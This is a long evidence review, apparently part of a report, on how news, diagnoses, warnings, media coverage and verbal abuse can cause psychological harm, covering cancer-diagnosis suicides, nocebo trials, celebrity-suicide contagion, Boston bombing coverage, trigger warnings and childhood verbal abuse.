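The absolute risk was small. Twenty-nine patients died by suicide in the first week and 260 in the first year. That is about 5 in every 100,000 patients during the week, compared with fewer than one at the ordinary rate, and about 60 in every 100,000 over the year, compared with about 19. So there were roughly 40 extra suicides in the year for every 100,000 patients, or one for every 2,400.

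The timing of the suicides suggests that the news of cancer, more than the disease itself, causes them. Cancer and its treatment can be painful and exhausting, but a tumour has usually been growing for months or years before anyone finds it, and it barely changes between the day before the diagnosis and the day after. If the illness were the main cause, we would expect the risk to rise as the disease progressed, but it falls. A later study of 1,070,876 Japanese patients, *Suicide, other externally caused injuries, and cardiovascular disease*, put the suicide rate at 4.4 times that of the general population in the first month and 1.3 times in the second year.

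For patients who died, Fang and colleagues also made a comparison with an earlier time in the same patient's life, which rules out explanations based on fixed traits, such as a lifelong tendency to depression. The results were much the same. But this method can't rule out things that changed at about the same time as the diagnosis. Many people see a doctor because they have suddenly got worse, and someone who learns that she has cancer after a week of severe pain in hospital has to cope with the pain as well as the news. The fall in risk is also ambiguous, because treatment makes many patients feel better.

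The risk was especially high for cancers with a poor prognosis. *Suicide Risk and Associated Factors in Patients with Pancreatic Cancer*, a systematic review, describes one study in which the suicide rate was almost ten times the normal rate in the first two months. We would expect this pattern if the news caused the deaths, since worse news should hurt more, but worse cancers also make people more ill.

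Prostate cancer offers a better test because the way doctors found it changed. In the 1990s, the PSA blood test became common in the United States and picked up many tumours in men who felt well. Fang and Keating, in *Immediate Risk of Suicide and Cardiovascular Death After a Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, studied 342,497 American patients diagnosed between 1979 and 2004. The men had a raised risk of suicide in the first year, especially the first three months, but this was no longer apparent once PSA testing was widespread. Hearing the word "cancer" therefore can't be enough to raise the risk noticeably. It is unclear whether the later patients did better because they were less ill or because their doctors had less frightening news for them.

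The effects of bad news can be separated most clearly from those of disease in people who received the news but were healthy. Brodersen and Siersma (2013) followed Danish women whose breast screening had suggested cancer but who did not have it. Three years after the all-clear, they still reported more negative effects, including on their sleep and mood, than women whose screening had been normal. These effects were far milder than the outcomes in the Swedish study. But no tumour could have caused them, so a frightening message about one's own body can have effects that last after it is corrected.

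Patients in the Swedish study were also 5.6 times as likely as people without cancer to die of cardiovascular causes in the first week. 1,318 of them did, many more than died by suicide. Severe stress can trigger a heart attack, so the news may have caused some of these deaths too. But cancer also makes blood clot more easily and surgery strains the heart, so these deaths are weaker evidence about the effect of words.

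The news probably accounts for much of the rise in suicide in the first days, although nobody can say exactly how much. Even without knowing this, hospitals can help, because they know when the most dangerous period begins and it is short enough for staff to check on patients, give them a crisis line number and involve their families.

### Learning a genetic risk

People who are still well can learn news as grave as a cancer diagnosis from a genetic test. Huntington's disease is an incurable, inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age and gradually destroys control over movement, thinking and mood. A person with the full mutation will almost certainly develop it if they live long enough. When laboratories became able to predict the disease, many doctors feared that a bad result would lead to suicide.

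*A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide* surveyed testing centres about 4,527 people who had taken the test for Huntington's disease. Forty-four of them, just under 1%, had died by suicide, attempted it or entered a psychiatric hospital. All five who died already had signs of the disease, as did 11 of the 21 who survived an attempt and 8 of the 18 who entered hospital. Huntington's often causes depression and impulsive behaviour, so the disease itself may explain many of these cases. In *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease*, a separate study of patients and their relatives, nine of the eleven people who attempted suicide had already developed the disease.

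But the news does seem to have hurt some people. Thirteen people without symptoms had one of these crises within a year of the test, and 11 of them had received a bad result. If good and bad results were about equally common and made no difference to the risk, we would expect only six or seven. People who were unemployed or had a psychiatric history within the previous five years also had a higher risk. Without a comparison group of similar people who had not taken the test, we can't tell how many of the 44 would have had a crisis anyway.

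Huntington's may be unusual. *Psychosocial Impact of Predictive Genetic Testing in Hereditary Heart Diseases* cites a systematic review that found no significant increase in anxiety or distress from predictive tests for heart disease, cancer and brain disease, except for Huntington's. In the heart patients' families that the paper studied, anxiety rose while people waited for their results and then went back down. Afterwards, 23.3% had meaningful anxiety, compared with 21.6% of the French population.

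The best evidence comes from REVEAL, a randomised trial on Alzheimer's disease. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's without making it certain. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer’s Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports on 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with the disease. The researchers randomly assigned 111 to learn which variants they carried and 51 to receive only a general risk estimate based on age, sex and family history.

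Over the following year, the two groups' average scores were almost identical: 4.5 and 4.4 on a 63-point anxiety scale, and 8.8 and 8.7 on a 60-point depression scale. The researchers could rule out an average effect as large as five points, the difference they considered clinically meaningful. Those who learned that they carried ε4 were more distressed about the test than those who learned that they didn't (8.5 against 4.8 out of 75), but both scores were well below 20, where significant distress may begin. Some people who didn't get their results were annoyed at not being told, and 16% of that group dropped out, compared with 5% of the group that did get them.

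A trial this small could easily miss a rare harm. Only 53 people learned that they carried ε4. If none of 53 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18 by the usual statistical standard, whereas the extra suicides after a cancer diagnosis amounted to one in 2,400. Thirteen participants, including six of the carriers, scored high enough on anxiety or depression for the researchers to check on them. None of them blamed the genetic result, but people are not always right about why they feel bad. Two of the six carriers were among only three people in the trial who had two copies of ε4, which carries the highest risk, though that may be a coincidence.

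A later and much larger study, *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* (Grill, Raman and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3,414 people aged 55 to 80 who learned both their APOE result and whether a brain scan had found amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's. One to three days later, those with the best results on both tests scored an average of 5.5 out of 75 for intrusive thoughts and avoidance. Those with the worst results on both averaged 14.1, still below the clinical range, but their scores varied widely (standard deviation 12.4), so some people must have scored well above the average. The distress may also fade. In *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants*, which covered 199 healthy adults, those who learned they had raised amyloid were no more depressed and slightly less anxious six months later.

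Learning about a risk of Alzheimer's seems much safer than learning that one has cancer. Part of the reason must be that a risk is better news than a disease, and that dementia may be decades away or never come. The way people received the news may also have protected them. The REVEAL participants attended a 90-minute group session about what the test could and couldn't show, met a genetic counsellor individually and could change their minds, as many did. Of the 301 people first interviewed by telephone, nearly half dropped out or failed the screening before anyone was assigned to a group. The screening excluded people who were already very anxious or depressed. Those who volunteered without being approached also had lower anxiety and depression scores afterwards.

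A cancer patient has none of these safeguards. She may have gone to the doctor about a cough, and nobody checks whether she is in a good state to hear the diagnosis. REVEAL therefore supports giving genetic results to prepared adults who want them, but it provides little evidence about people who read their results on a website without preparation. We also can't tell from the trial how much the counselling helped, because every participant received it.

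### How expecting symptoms can produce them

Information about a disease can also affect how well people function. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a review, describes research in which learning their APOE results had little effect on people's moods but made them rate their memories as worse and do worse on memory tests. They already had the gene before they got the results, so expecting to be forgetful probably caused the change. Symptoms caused by expecting them are called the nocebo effect, the unpleasant counterpart of the placebo effect.

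Suppose a man starts taking a new tablet and reads in the leaflet that it can cause muscle pain. He becomes anxious, which can itself tense his muscles, speed up his heart and upset his stomach. He also starts to pay attention to his legs and notices an ache. The pain is real, but he mistakenly blames the tablet, although he has had similar aches for years, usually after gardening. The mistake confirms his fear, so he checks his legs more often and finds more aches. *Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can also come to expect side effects from watching or listening to others who have them.

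When a patient has symptoms, it is hard to tell whether the drug or his expectation caused them, since in either case they would start when he took the tablets and stop when he gave them up. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, found a way to separate the two causes in a trial called SAMSON. They recruited 60 people who had given up statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical tablets with no active ingredient, and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app.

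The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in months with the dummy tablets and 16.3 in months with the statin. The dummy tablets thus added 7.4 points and the statin 8.3, so about 90% of the extra symptoms in the statin months came from taking a tablet at all. People stopped early because of intolerable symptoms in 17% of the dummy months and 22% of the statin months, and they recovered as quickly after stopping the dummy tablets as after stopping the statin.

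The 90% figure applies to the group as a whole. The researchers had planned to calculate it for each person, but the results were too unstable because some people had almost no extra symptoms on statins, which meant dividing by a number near zero. The figure also comes from people who had already had a bad experience with statins and would be more wary than first-time users. Their expectations may have come from that experience as much as from anything they had read or heard, so SAMSON is better evidence for the effects of expectation than for the effects of language.

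Discussing the results with participants seemed to help. A doctor and a nurse went through each person's own results with them, and six months after the trial half of the 60 were taking statins again. Eighteen still refused because of side effects.

Vaccine trials produced similar symptoms on a much larger scale. *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas, Bender and colleagues, 2022) combined reports on 45,380 participants. Among people given placebo injections, 35% reported a general symptom, most often headache or fatigue, after the first dose, and 32% did after the second. The rates for the real vaccine work out at about 46% and just over 60%. Haas and colleagues attribute 76% of the general symptoms after the first dose of vaccine, and 52% after the second, to nocebo responses.

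Those percentages are probably too high, because many people have a headache or feel tired in any given week, and the vaccine trials had no group that received no injection. SAMSON included months without tablets, and the average symptom score in those months was just over half the average in the dummy-tablet months. If the same were true of the vaccine trials, expectation would explain well under half of the symptoms after the first real dose. It would still account for a large number of headaches, because billions of people have had the vaccine.

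The best way to test whether words alone can set off these symptoms is to vary only what people are told. Some people who live near wind turbines report headaches, dizziness, nausea and poor sleep. These complaints are usually blamed on infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear, but *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* proposes that negative expectations cause them. Crichton, Dodd and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 54 volunteers in New Zealand to watch one of two presentations. One used material from the internet to suggest that infrasound makes people ill, and the other suggested that it doesn't. Everyone then sat through ten minutes of infrasound and ten minutes of silence that they believed was infrasound. Those who had seen the warning reported more symptoms, and stronger ones, during both sessions, while the others reported no change.

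Here the warning must have caused the symptoms, because volunteers were randomly assigned to see it and the silence could not have hurt anyone. The volunteers spent only a short time in the laboratory, so the experiment can't show that warnings cause years of bad sleep. But surveys of residents support the same explanation. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* describes one in which 15% of people living within 2.5 km of a turbine blamed infrasound for symptoms. In tests, infrasound did not change people's heart rate or how annoyed they felt, and those with symptoms were no more sensitive to it than anyone else.

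Studies that only ask people what they believe provide weaker evidence that expectation causes symptoms. *Symptom Presentation in Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance With Attribution to Electromagnetic Fields* reanalysed two experiments on people who think phone masts make them ill. Participants felt worse when they judged that a mast was on, whether or not it was. That fits a nocebo effect, but they may also have judged that the mast was on because they already felt worse.

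### Mental-health awareness and self-diagnosis

Lessons about mental illness might make healthy people think they have one, much as warnings about turbines can make healthy people feel ill. Schools and universities teach these lessons to reduce stigma and encourage people to seek help, and they have had some success at both. But students who learn the signs of a disorder can also use it to explain ordinary bad days.

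Sandra and colleagues tested this with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), whose symptoms include forgetfulness and trouble finishing things. They invited 18- to 25-year-olds with no psychiatric diagnosis to a study described as being about the quality of health workshops, and excluded anyone who scored high on an ADHD questionnaire. They randomly assigned groups of students to one of three half-hour workshops. The first was about ADHD and included a video of a well-known advocate describing her own diagnosis. The second used the same ADHD material, but added a ten-minute explanation of the nocebo effect beforehand and a writing exercise afterward on what else might explain the students' symptoms. The third, the control, was about sleep and dreams. In all, 215 students completed the study.

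The students rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before the workshop, after it, and a week later. The table gives the percentage who chose 3 or more.

| Workshop | Before | Just after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with nocebo explanation | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep and dreams | 29% | 27% | 30% |

The ADHD workshop doubled the proportion of students who thought they might have the disorder, and most of the effect remained a week later. Explaining the nocebo effect to students halved the immediate increase, and a week later those students did not differ significantly from the controls.

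But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so some of the 58% had only stopped disagreeing. Some may have been right that they had ADHD, because the researchers kept students whose questionnaire scores suggested a moderate risk of it. The writing exercises may also have influenced the answers, because the ADHD group had to write about whether their symptoms might mean they had ADHD, while the other group had to think of different explanations. The trial therefore can't show how much of the protection came from learning about the nocebo effect.

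The workshop did not increase the students' ADHD symptoms, general distress or memory failures. Their new belief would harm them only if it led to something else, such as unnecessary medication or giving up on a difficult course. The researchers did not measure whether anyone later sought a diagnosis.

Sandra and colleagues review other studies that found much the same pattern. Posts that present anxiety disorders as normal led healthy people to diagnose themselves with anxiety, but not to feel more anxious. Giving people a broader definition of trauma made them more likely to call a mildly upsetting experience traumatic, again without making them more anxious. But some mental-health programmes in schools have lowered pupils' well-being or worsened their emotional difficulties. Weeks of lessons may have effects that a half-hour workshop doesn't, especially on pupils who are already struggling.

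### Symptoms that spread from person to person

Expectations can spread through a community. *The Pattern of Complaints about Australian Wind Farms* found that complaints about turbines did not match where and when companies had built them. Most wind farms had never had a complaint about noise or health. Of the 129 people known to have complained, 94 lived near six farms that campaigners had targeted, and nearly all had first complained after 2009, when opponents began to talk about health. Campaigners may have chosen places where people were already unhappy, or encouraged people with existing symptoms to speak up. But it is hard to see why infrasound would have harmed so few people before 2009.

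In mass psychogenic illness, symptoms spread through a group without a physical cause that can explain them. In November 1998, a teacher at a high school in Tennessee noticed a smell like petrol and soon had a headache, nausea and trouble breathing. Some of her students felt ill too, and the school evacuated everyone. That day 80 students and 19 staff went to hospital. When the school reopened five days later, another 71 people went to hospital. Government investigators tested the air, the water and people's blood and found nothing to explain the symptoms. People who had seen someone fall ill, or knew that a classmate had, were more likely to have symptoms.

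Investigators can never rule out a chemical that disappeared before they arrived, but experiments can produce symptoms in a group of people using a harmless substance. Lorber, Mazzoni and Kirsch (2007) had students inhale such a substance after telling them it might be toxic and could cause symptoms such as headache and nausea. These students reported more symptoms than others who inhaled nothing. Some also watched a woman secretly working with the researchers inhale it and appear to fall ill. Seeing her made the symptoms worse among women but not men.

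Since about 2019, some outbreaks seem to have spread through online videos. Clinics in several countries began to see young people, most of them teenage girls, who had suddenly developed violent movements and outbursts of words. Many believed they had Tourette's syndrome, but Tourette's usually begins in early childhood with small movements such as blinking, and is more common in boys. Doctors call the new symptoms functional tic-like behaviours, meaning they are real and not deliberate but don't come from the same disorder as ordinary tics. Sandra and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that social media may have increased both these behaviours and self-diagnosis with Tourette's.

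The clearest evidence comes from patients in Hanover, Germany, whose movements and phrases closely resembled those in a popular series of YouTube videos about living with Tourette's (Müller-Vahl et al., 2022). Some shouted the same words. It is very unlikely that so many people came up with these independently, so the videos almost certainly shaped the symptoms.

The videos may not have been the reason these people fell ill in the first place. Millions of people watched videos about tics, and only a tiny proportion developed any. Many of the patients at the clinics already had anxiety or depression, and the rise coincided with the isolation of the pandemic. Without the videos, some of them might have developed other functional symptoms, such as fainting or seizures. But Müller-Vahl and colleagues report that some patients recovered quickly and completely once doctors told them that they did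 not have Tourette's. In those patients, at least, believing that they had the condition probably helped keep the symptoms going.

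## What repeated exposure to disturbing material does

A person can hear about a death once in passing, or follow the coverage for hours a day until it ends. If the amount and manner of exposure matter more than the subject, the same subject should do harm in some forms but not others. Suicide is the best test case because researchers have studied the effects of media reports about it, of people's accounts of getting through a suicidal crisis, and of doctors asking patients about it.

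### Suicides after news of a celebrity's death

In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero takes his own life, and people soon reported that young men across Europe had done the same. Researchers now call a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide the Werther effect. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined 14 studies of media reports on celebrity suicides. Suicides in the general population rose by 13% in the weeks after the reports, with a plausible range of 8% to 18%. Deaths by the same method rose by 30% in 11 studies of reports that named the method.

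The absolute risk to any one reader is tiny. An earlier meta-analysis put the rise at 2.6 extra deaths per million people in the month after the reports. In a country of 50 million, that would still be about 130 deaths.

Researchers can't randomly assign celebrity deaths, but the timing of these deaths makes some alternative explanations unlikely. A rise in suicides in March can't have caused a singer's death in February. A recession might cause both, but recessions would have to coincide with celebrity deaths repeatedly, and they wouldn't explain why suicides by the reported method become more common. Publication bias is a more serious worry, because studies that found no rise seem to be missing from the literature. The true figure may therefore be lower than 13%. The studies also followed the population for two months at most, so they can't show how many of the people who died would otherwise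 have died later.

The rise in suicides after reports of a celebrity suicide varies a lot in size. In Japan, suicides rose by an average of 4.7% after reports of 109 celebrity suicides, according to *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review. In South Korea, Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, found a 16.4% rise within a day, with women and younger people the most affected.

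The size of the rise also depends on who died. In the studies that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined, suicides rose by 17% after the suicides of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities. According to the literature review, the suicides of famous villains and business leaders don't seem to have this effect. Learning of a suicide is therefore not enough to explain the rise. Readers may need to identify with the person, but popular entertainers also get more coverage, and these studies can't separate the two explanations.

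Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found no clear effect from news about suicide in general. Each additional article was associated with 0.2% more suicides, usually on the next day, and the true figure could easily be zero. But if the effects of articles multiply, about 60 of them at 0.2% each would produce a 13% rise, and a famous person's death can generate far more than 60. So these studies don't rule out harm from the volume of coverage. They also counted every kind of article together, including ones that might save lives.

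*Is the narrative the message?* compared different kinds of reports about suicide. Suicides increased after reports with features that researchers consider harmful, declined after reports with protective features, and changed little after reports with neither. The comparison covers whole populations, so nobody knows whether the people who died had read the reports, but it suggests that how a journalist tells the story matters more than the subject.

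### Stories of recovery and questions about suicide

The Papageno effect is the protective effect of stories about people who get through a suicidal crisis. The name comes from Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, in which three boys talk the despairing bird-catcher Papageno out of killing himself.

Stories of hope and recovery, unlike news of a celebrity's death, are safe enough to test in randomised trials. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled six trials with 633 participants who were already vulnerable to suicide. Those who received a story of recovery had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards, by 0.22 standard deviations, than those who received material unrelated to suicide. The trials did not show that the stories made people more willing to seek help. Because the trials were randomised, they provide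 good evidence of cause and effect, but they followed people for up to four weeks and measured a milder outcome than the celebrity studies did, not deaths.

A song by the rapper Logic may have had a larger effect. Its title was the phone number of an American crisis line, and calls to the line increased greatly after the song's release. *Is the narrative the message?* cites a study in which suicides also fell when people were discussing the song most on social media. This evidence is not randomised, but the song reached far more people than any trial could.

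*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harm from asking patients about suicide. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by medical care.) Some doctors avoid asking because they fear putting the idea in patients' heads. Blades and colleagues reached a similar conclusion to the meta-analysis about research that exposes participants to questions and other material about suicide. According to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, they found that taking part often helped people, and helped adolescents about twice as much as adults.

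Even asking about suicide repeatedly does not seem to cause harm. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study that screened children every week, including a group at higher risk. In that group, children who completed the survey one week were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts the next. The study was too small to rule out modest harm, since the odds could have been as much as 47% higher, and none of this research could detect an effect as rare as one death in 385,000 people.

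Direct questions about suicide do not seem especially dangerous, even though doctors put them to people who are already at risk. Stories of recovery do not seem to make vulnerable people worse either. Both mention suicide, so the harm from celebrity coverage probably comes from something other than the mention, such as details of the method, the volume of reports or a romantic picture of the death. But a doctor's question also comes with an offer of help, which may hide a small harm from the mention itself. It is also very different from one person urging another to suicide. *How to Ask About Suicide?* notes that researchers still know little about the best way to ask.

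Closer involvement with the subject may be riskier. *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use* followed young and middle-aged internet users and found that those who had looked for information about methods later had more suicidal thoughts. Those who had consulted anonymous strangers about their mental health did not, but they became more depressed or anxious. People whose condition is getting worse are more likely to search for methods, so the searches may have been a symptom of their decline as well as a cause of it.

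Suicidal thoughts also cluster among friends. Gavan and colleagues (2026) combined 65 publications, and National Elf Service's *Can You 'Catch' Suicide?* reports that people with a suicidal friend had about three times the odds of being suicidal themselves. There was no significant increase for people who knew only a suicidal acquaintance, and no link with deaths by suicide. If knowing about someone's suicidal thoughts were enough to spread them, the odds should also rise among acquaintances. The clustering could arise because friends often choose each other for being alike, and may have the same troubles at home or at school. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and reviewers rated just seven as good.

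Guidelines for journalists, which follow this research closely, advise leaving out the method and location of a suicide, not presenting suicide as a solution, and telling readers where to find help, such as the 988 line in the United States and Canada or Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) found that reports were 33% more likely to leave out the method after guidelines came in. Only three studies had checked whether suicides fell, too few to tell.

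### Hours of coverage after the Boston Marathon bombing

In April 2013, two bombs at the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014), in *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, surveyed 4,675 Americans two to four weeks later. They asked respondents how many hours a day they had spent on bombing coverage in the first week, and how often they had experienced each of 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge. Stress scores could range from 30 to 180 and averaged 43.

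People who followed six or more hours of coverage a day scored 15.6 points higher than those who followed less than an hour and a half, after adjusting for differences such as previous mental illness, income and experience of earlier disasters. Direct exposure to the bombing added only 5.7 points.

The comparison does not show that watching the bombing on television was worse than being there. About 449 people counted as directly exposed, but only about 53 of them had been at or near the site. Most of the others had somebody close to them there. A later review, *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024), described heavy media exposure as a stronger predictor of stress than being at the site. The original analysis can't support this, because it did not separately compare heavy viewers with those 53 people.

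The six-hour figure can count the same hour more than once, because the researchers added up the time spent on each kind of media. Someone who scrolled through the news for three hours with the television on counted as having six hours of exposure. At least one participant's total came to 33 hours a day.

Still, about 4.5% of the whole sample had enough symptoms to count as highly stressed, and the heaviest viewers had more than nine times the odds of being in this group. The researchers did not diagnose any of them with acute stress disorder, because most had not been exposed to the bombing in a way that met the DSM's criteria.

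Fear may also lead people to look for more news. Holman and colleagues had pre-bombing data on most participants' television habits and on any doctor's diagnosis of depression or anxiety, and adjusting for these barely changed the results. But someone with no such history may have kept watching because they were terrified on the first day. The researchers thought it most plausible that stress and viewing each increased the other. Studies of people who spend hours with chatbots have the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

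For *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019) followed 4,165 people for three years after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. People who had followed more coverage of the bombing had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months later. Those with more symptoms were more worried about future disasters at the second anniversary. When a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, people who already had more symptoms or worry followed more of the coverage and reported more acute stress.

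The objection is partly right, because distress did predict how much people later watched. The evidence that watching also causes distress is weaker. Viewing came before the symptoms at six months, but the main analysis did not adjust for how upset people had been in the first days, so early terror could have led to both. A study by some of the same researchers after the September 11 attacks did adjust for early stress, and people who had watched more in the first week still developed more symptoms over the next three years. Thompson also told PBS that people with earlier mental health problems did not account for the cycle. Heavy viewing seems likely to add to distress, though probably by less than the 15.6-point difference suggests.

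Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* compared periods with more and less recent coverage of the marathon bombing. When there had been more coverage, people reported less distress and startled less in response to threats. The distress result is weak because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The study also measured how much coverage there was, not how much each person watched. But as its title indicates, the tone of the coverage may matter as well as the amount, since coverage of the bombing can include stories such as a survivor learning to run again.

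Repeated exposure is not always harmful, since some treatments for PTSD rely on it. But Holman and colleagues stress that patients start these treatments only after the disorder has developed, whereas the viewers in their study were watching in the first week after the event.

### Words, images and people who see them for a living

The Boston study can't show how much of the stress came from words because it counted television, radio, print and social media together. The later review by Holman and colleagues describes a separate analysis in which people who had more often seen bloody images of the bombing were more fearful and coped less well six months later, even after adjusting for hours of coverage. Graphic pictures may therefore have an effect that a plain account of the same facts does not, a risk Bostrom calls an evocation hazard. But people partly choose what they look at. After ISIS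 released videos of beheadings in 2014, Americans who had watched at least part of one were more likely to have experienced violence and to fear terrorism.

Randomly assigning people to see such images would remove this problem, but the experiments so far don't help much. Most used fictional violence, which viewers know is not real. In the few that used real images, researchers mostly studied small groups of students and asked them how unpleasant a picture was or how angry it made them, instead of measuring lasting distress.

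Content moderators have less choice about what they see. They check posts that may break a website's rules, and some view thousands of disturbing images or videos a day. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* that moderators have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of PTSD, including unwanted memories of what they have seen.

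*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed around 130 moderators about how often they saw distressing material. More than a quarter saw it every day. This group scored 4.5 points higher on psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. Symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, followed the same pattern. The two less exposed groups hardly differed. This suggests that most of the harm begins when exposure becomes daily and people have no time to recover, although the sample was small.

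Another weakness of the survey is that it asked moderators about content they found distressing, and a moderator who was already depressed might find more of the same posts upsetting. Moderators who were coping badly may also have left the job before the survey, which would make the work look safer than it is.

The survey does not separate text from images. Hate speech, much of it written, was the most common kind of harmful material, and 77% of moderators had seen it. But 34% had seen material showing the sexual abuse of children, and we cannot tell from the published comparison which of these caused the harm. It would help to compare moderators who handle only text with those who handle only images, ideally after randomly assigning them to the two jobs.

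People who test AI models for harmful output often work with text. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that this work may be as hard on them as content moderation is on moderators, because they have to invent ways to make a model produce disturbing material, then read and document the results. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence on mental health comes mostly from moderators.

So the strongest evidence that repeated words can do serious harm still comes from suicide reporting, because a newspaper can describe a death and its method without pictures.

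### Trigger warnings

Holman and colleagues recommended that broadcasters warn viewers before showing distressing images. A warning might let people prepare themselves, so that the material upsets them less, or it might lead vulnerable people to avoid it.

Experiments suggest that trigger warnings usually neither reduce distress nor lead people to avoid the material. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings made people more anxious while they waited for the material and no less upset once they saw it. The warnings did not reliably lead people to avoid it, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* describes six further experiments, by Sanson and colleagues, in which warnings made no meaningful difference to negative feelings,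 unwanted thoughts or avoidance.

The extra anxiety that trigger warnings cause beforehand is a small harm. Bellet and colleagues also found that the warnings made some readers more anxious, but nobody has shown that they cause lasting illness.

Warnings may fail to prepare people because they contain so little information. From "This article discusses violence", a reader learns to expect something bad but not what to do about it. People in the REVEAL trial received counselling far more thorough than this before learning their genetic risk of Alzheimer's.

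Warnings also don't limit how much people watch. Someone who has followed coverage of a bombing for six hours already knows what the next clip will contain. If the Boston researchers are right about repetition, advice to switch off after an hour would help this viewer more than another warning. Researchers could test this after the next widely covered attack by randomly assigning people to receive the advice, a warning or neither, and measuring their symptoms six months later.

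## How abuse, isolation and group pressure cause harm through words

A child whose father insults her every day can't get away from his words as easily as a viewer can turn off television coverage of a disaster. She also depends on him for food, a home and much of what she believes about herself. If the social environment makes words more harmful, some of the worst effects should appear in relationships like this one, which are hard for the listener to leave.

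### Verbal abuse in childhood

Adults who remember verbal abuse from childhood are about as likely to have low well-being as those who remember physical abuse. *Comparative relationships between physical and verbal abuse of children* (Bellis, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) combined seven surveys of 20,687 adults in England and Wales. The surveys asked whether people had suffered each kind of abuse before they were 18, and how often in the past two weeks they had felt, for example, optimistic, relaxed or close to others. Low well-being meant a score more than one standard deviation below the average. The percentages in the table allow for differences in age, sex, ethnicity, local poverty, sexual abuse and domestic violence.

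| Abuse remembered from childhood | Low well-being | Never or rarely felt close to others |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.0% | 7.7% |
| Physical only | 22.4% | 9.9% |
| Verbal only | 23.8% | 13.6% |
| Both | 29.1% | 18.2% |

If verbal abuse caused the whole gap between the first and third rows, it would account for low well-being in about one in 13 of the people who suffered it. The difference between physical and verbal abuse in the middle column is small enough that it could be due to chance.

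These figures depend on memory, and someone who is unhappy now may recall more insults, or judge them more harshly, than a happier sibling would. Bellis and colleagues did not measure how severe or frequent the abuse was, so a parent who was occasionally cruel counts the same as one who was cruel every day. Low well-being is also much milder than a disorder such as depression.

For diagnosed illness, the average effect of psychological violence looks larger than that of physical violence, but the evidence is less consistent. *Health effects associated with exposure of children to physical violence, psychological violence* (Flor, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined 111 studies, most of which had followed people over time. Psychological violence in childhood, which includes some non-verbal acts, was associated with 1.93 times the usual risk of major depression, and physical violence with 1.54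 times. But results varied widely across the 17 studies of psychological violence. After adjustment for this variation, the plausible range was 0.61 to 6.13, which includes no effect. The range for physical violence was 1.09 to 2.16.

A mother who screams at her son may also be depressed, and he may inherit her risk of depression. Baldwin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood maltreatment and mental health problems*, pooled 34 studies designed to separate the effects of maltreatment from those of genes and family background. Some compared identical twins, who share their genes and usually their home, but who had suffered different amounts of maltreatment. Across all kinds of maltreatment, the link with mental health problems fell from 0.56 standard deviations to 0.31 after accounting for these other influences. At 0.31, the average maltreated person has more symptoms than about 62% of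 other people, compared with 71% at 0.56.

Emotional abuse, which includes verbal abuse, was more strongly linked to mental health problems than physical or sexual abuse, but only three of the studies measured it. Even the twin comparisons leave some doubt, because a parent may pick on the twin who is already anxious or difficult. However, Baldwin and colleagues found similar results in studies that allowed for earlier mental health problems. Verbal abuse in childhood therefore probably causes some lasting harm, though much less than the raw comparisons suggest.

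### Coercive control by a partner

Adults can also be trapped by coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other through a lasting pattern of behaviour, such as monitoring her movements, cutting her off from friends, withholding money and threatening her children. Either partner in a couple might shout "You'll be sorry if you go out tonight" in a quarrel and regret it by morning, but the same words are an order when they come from a man who checks his wife's phone and has hurt her before.

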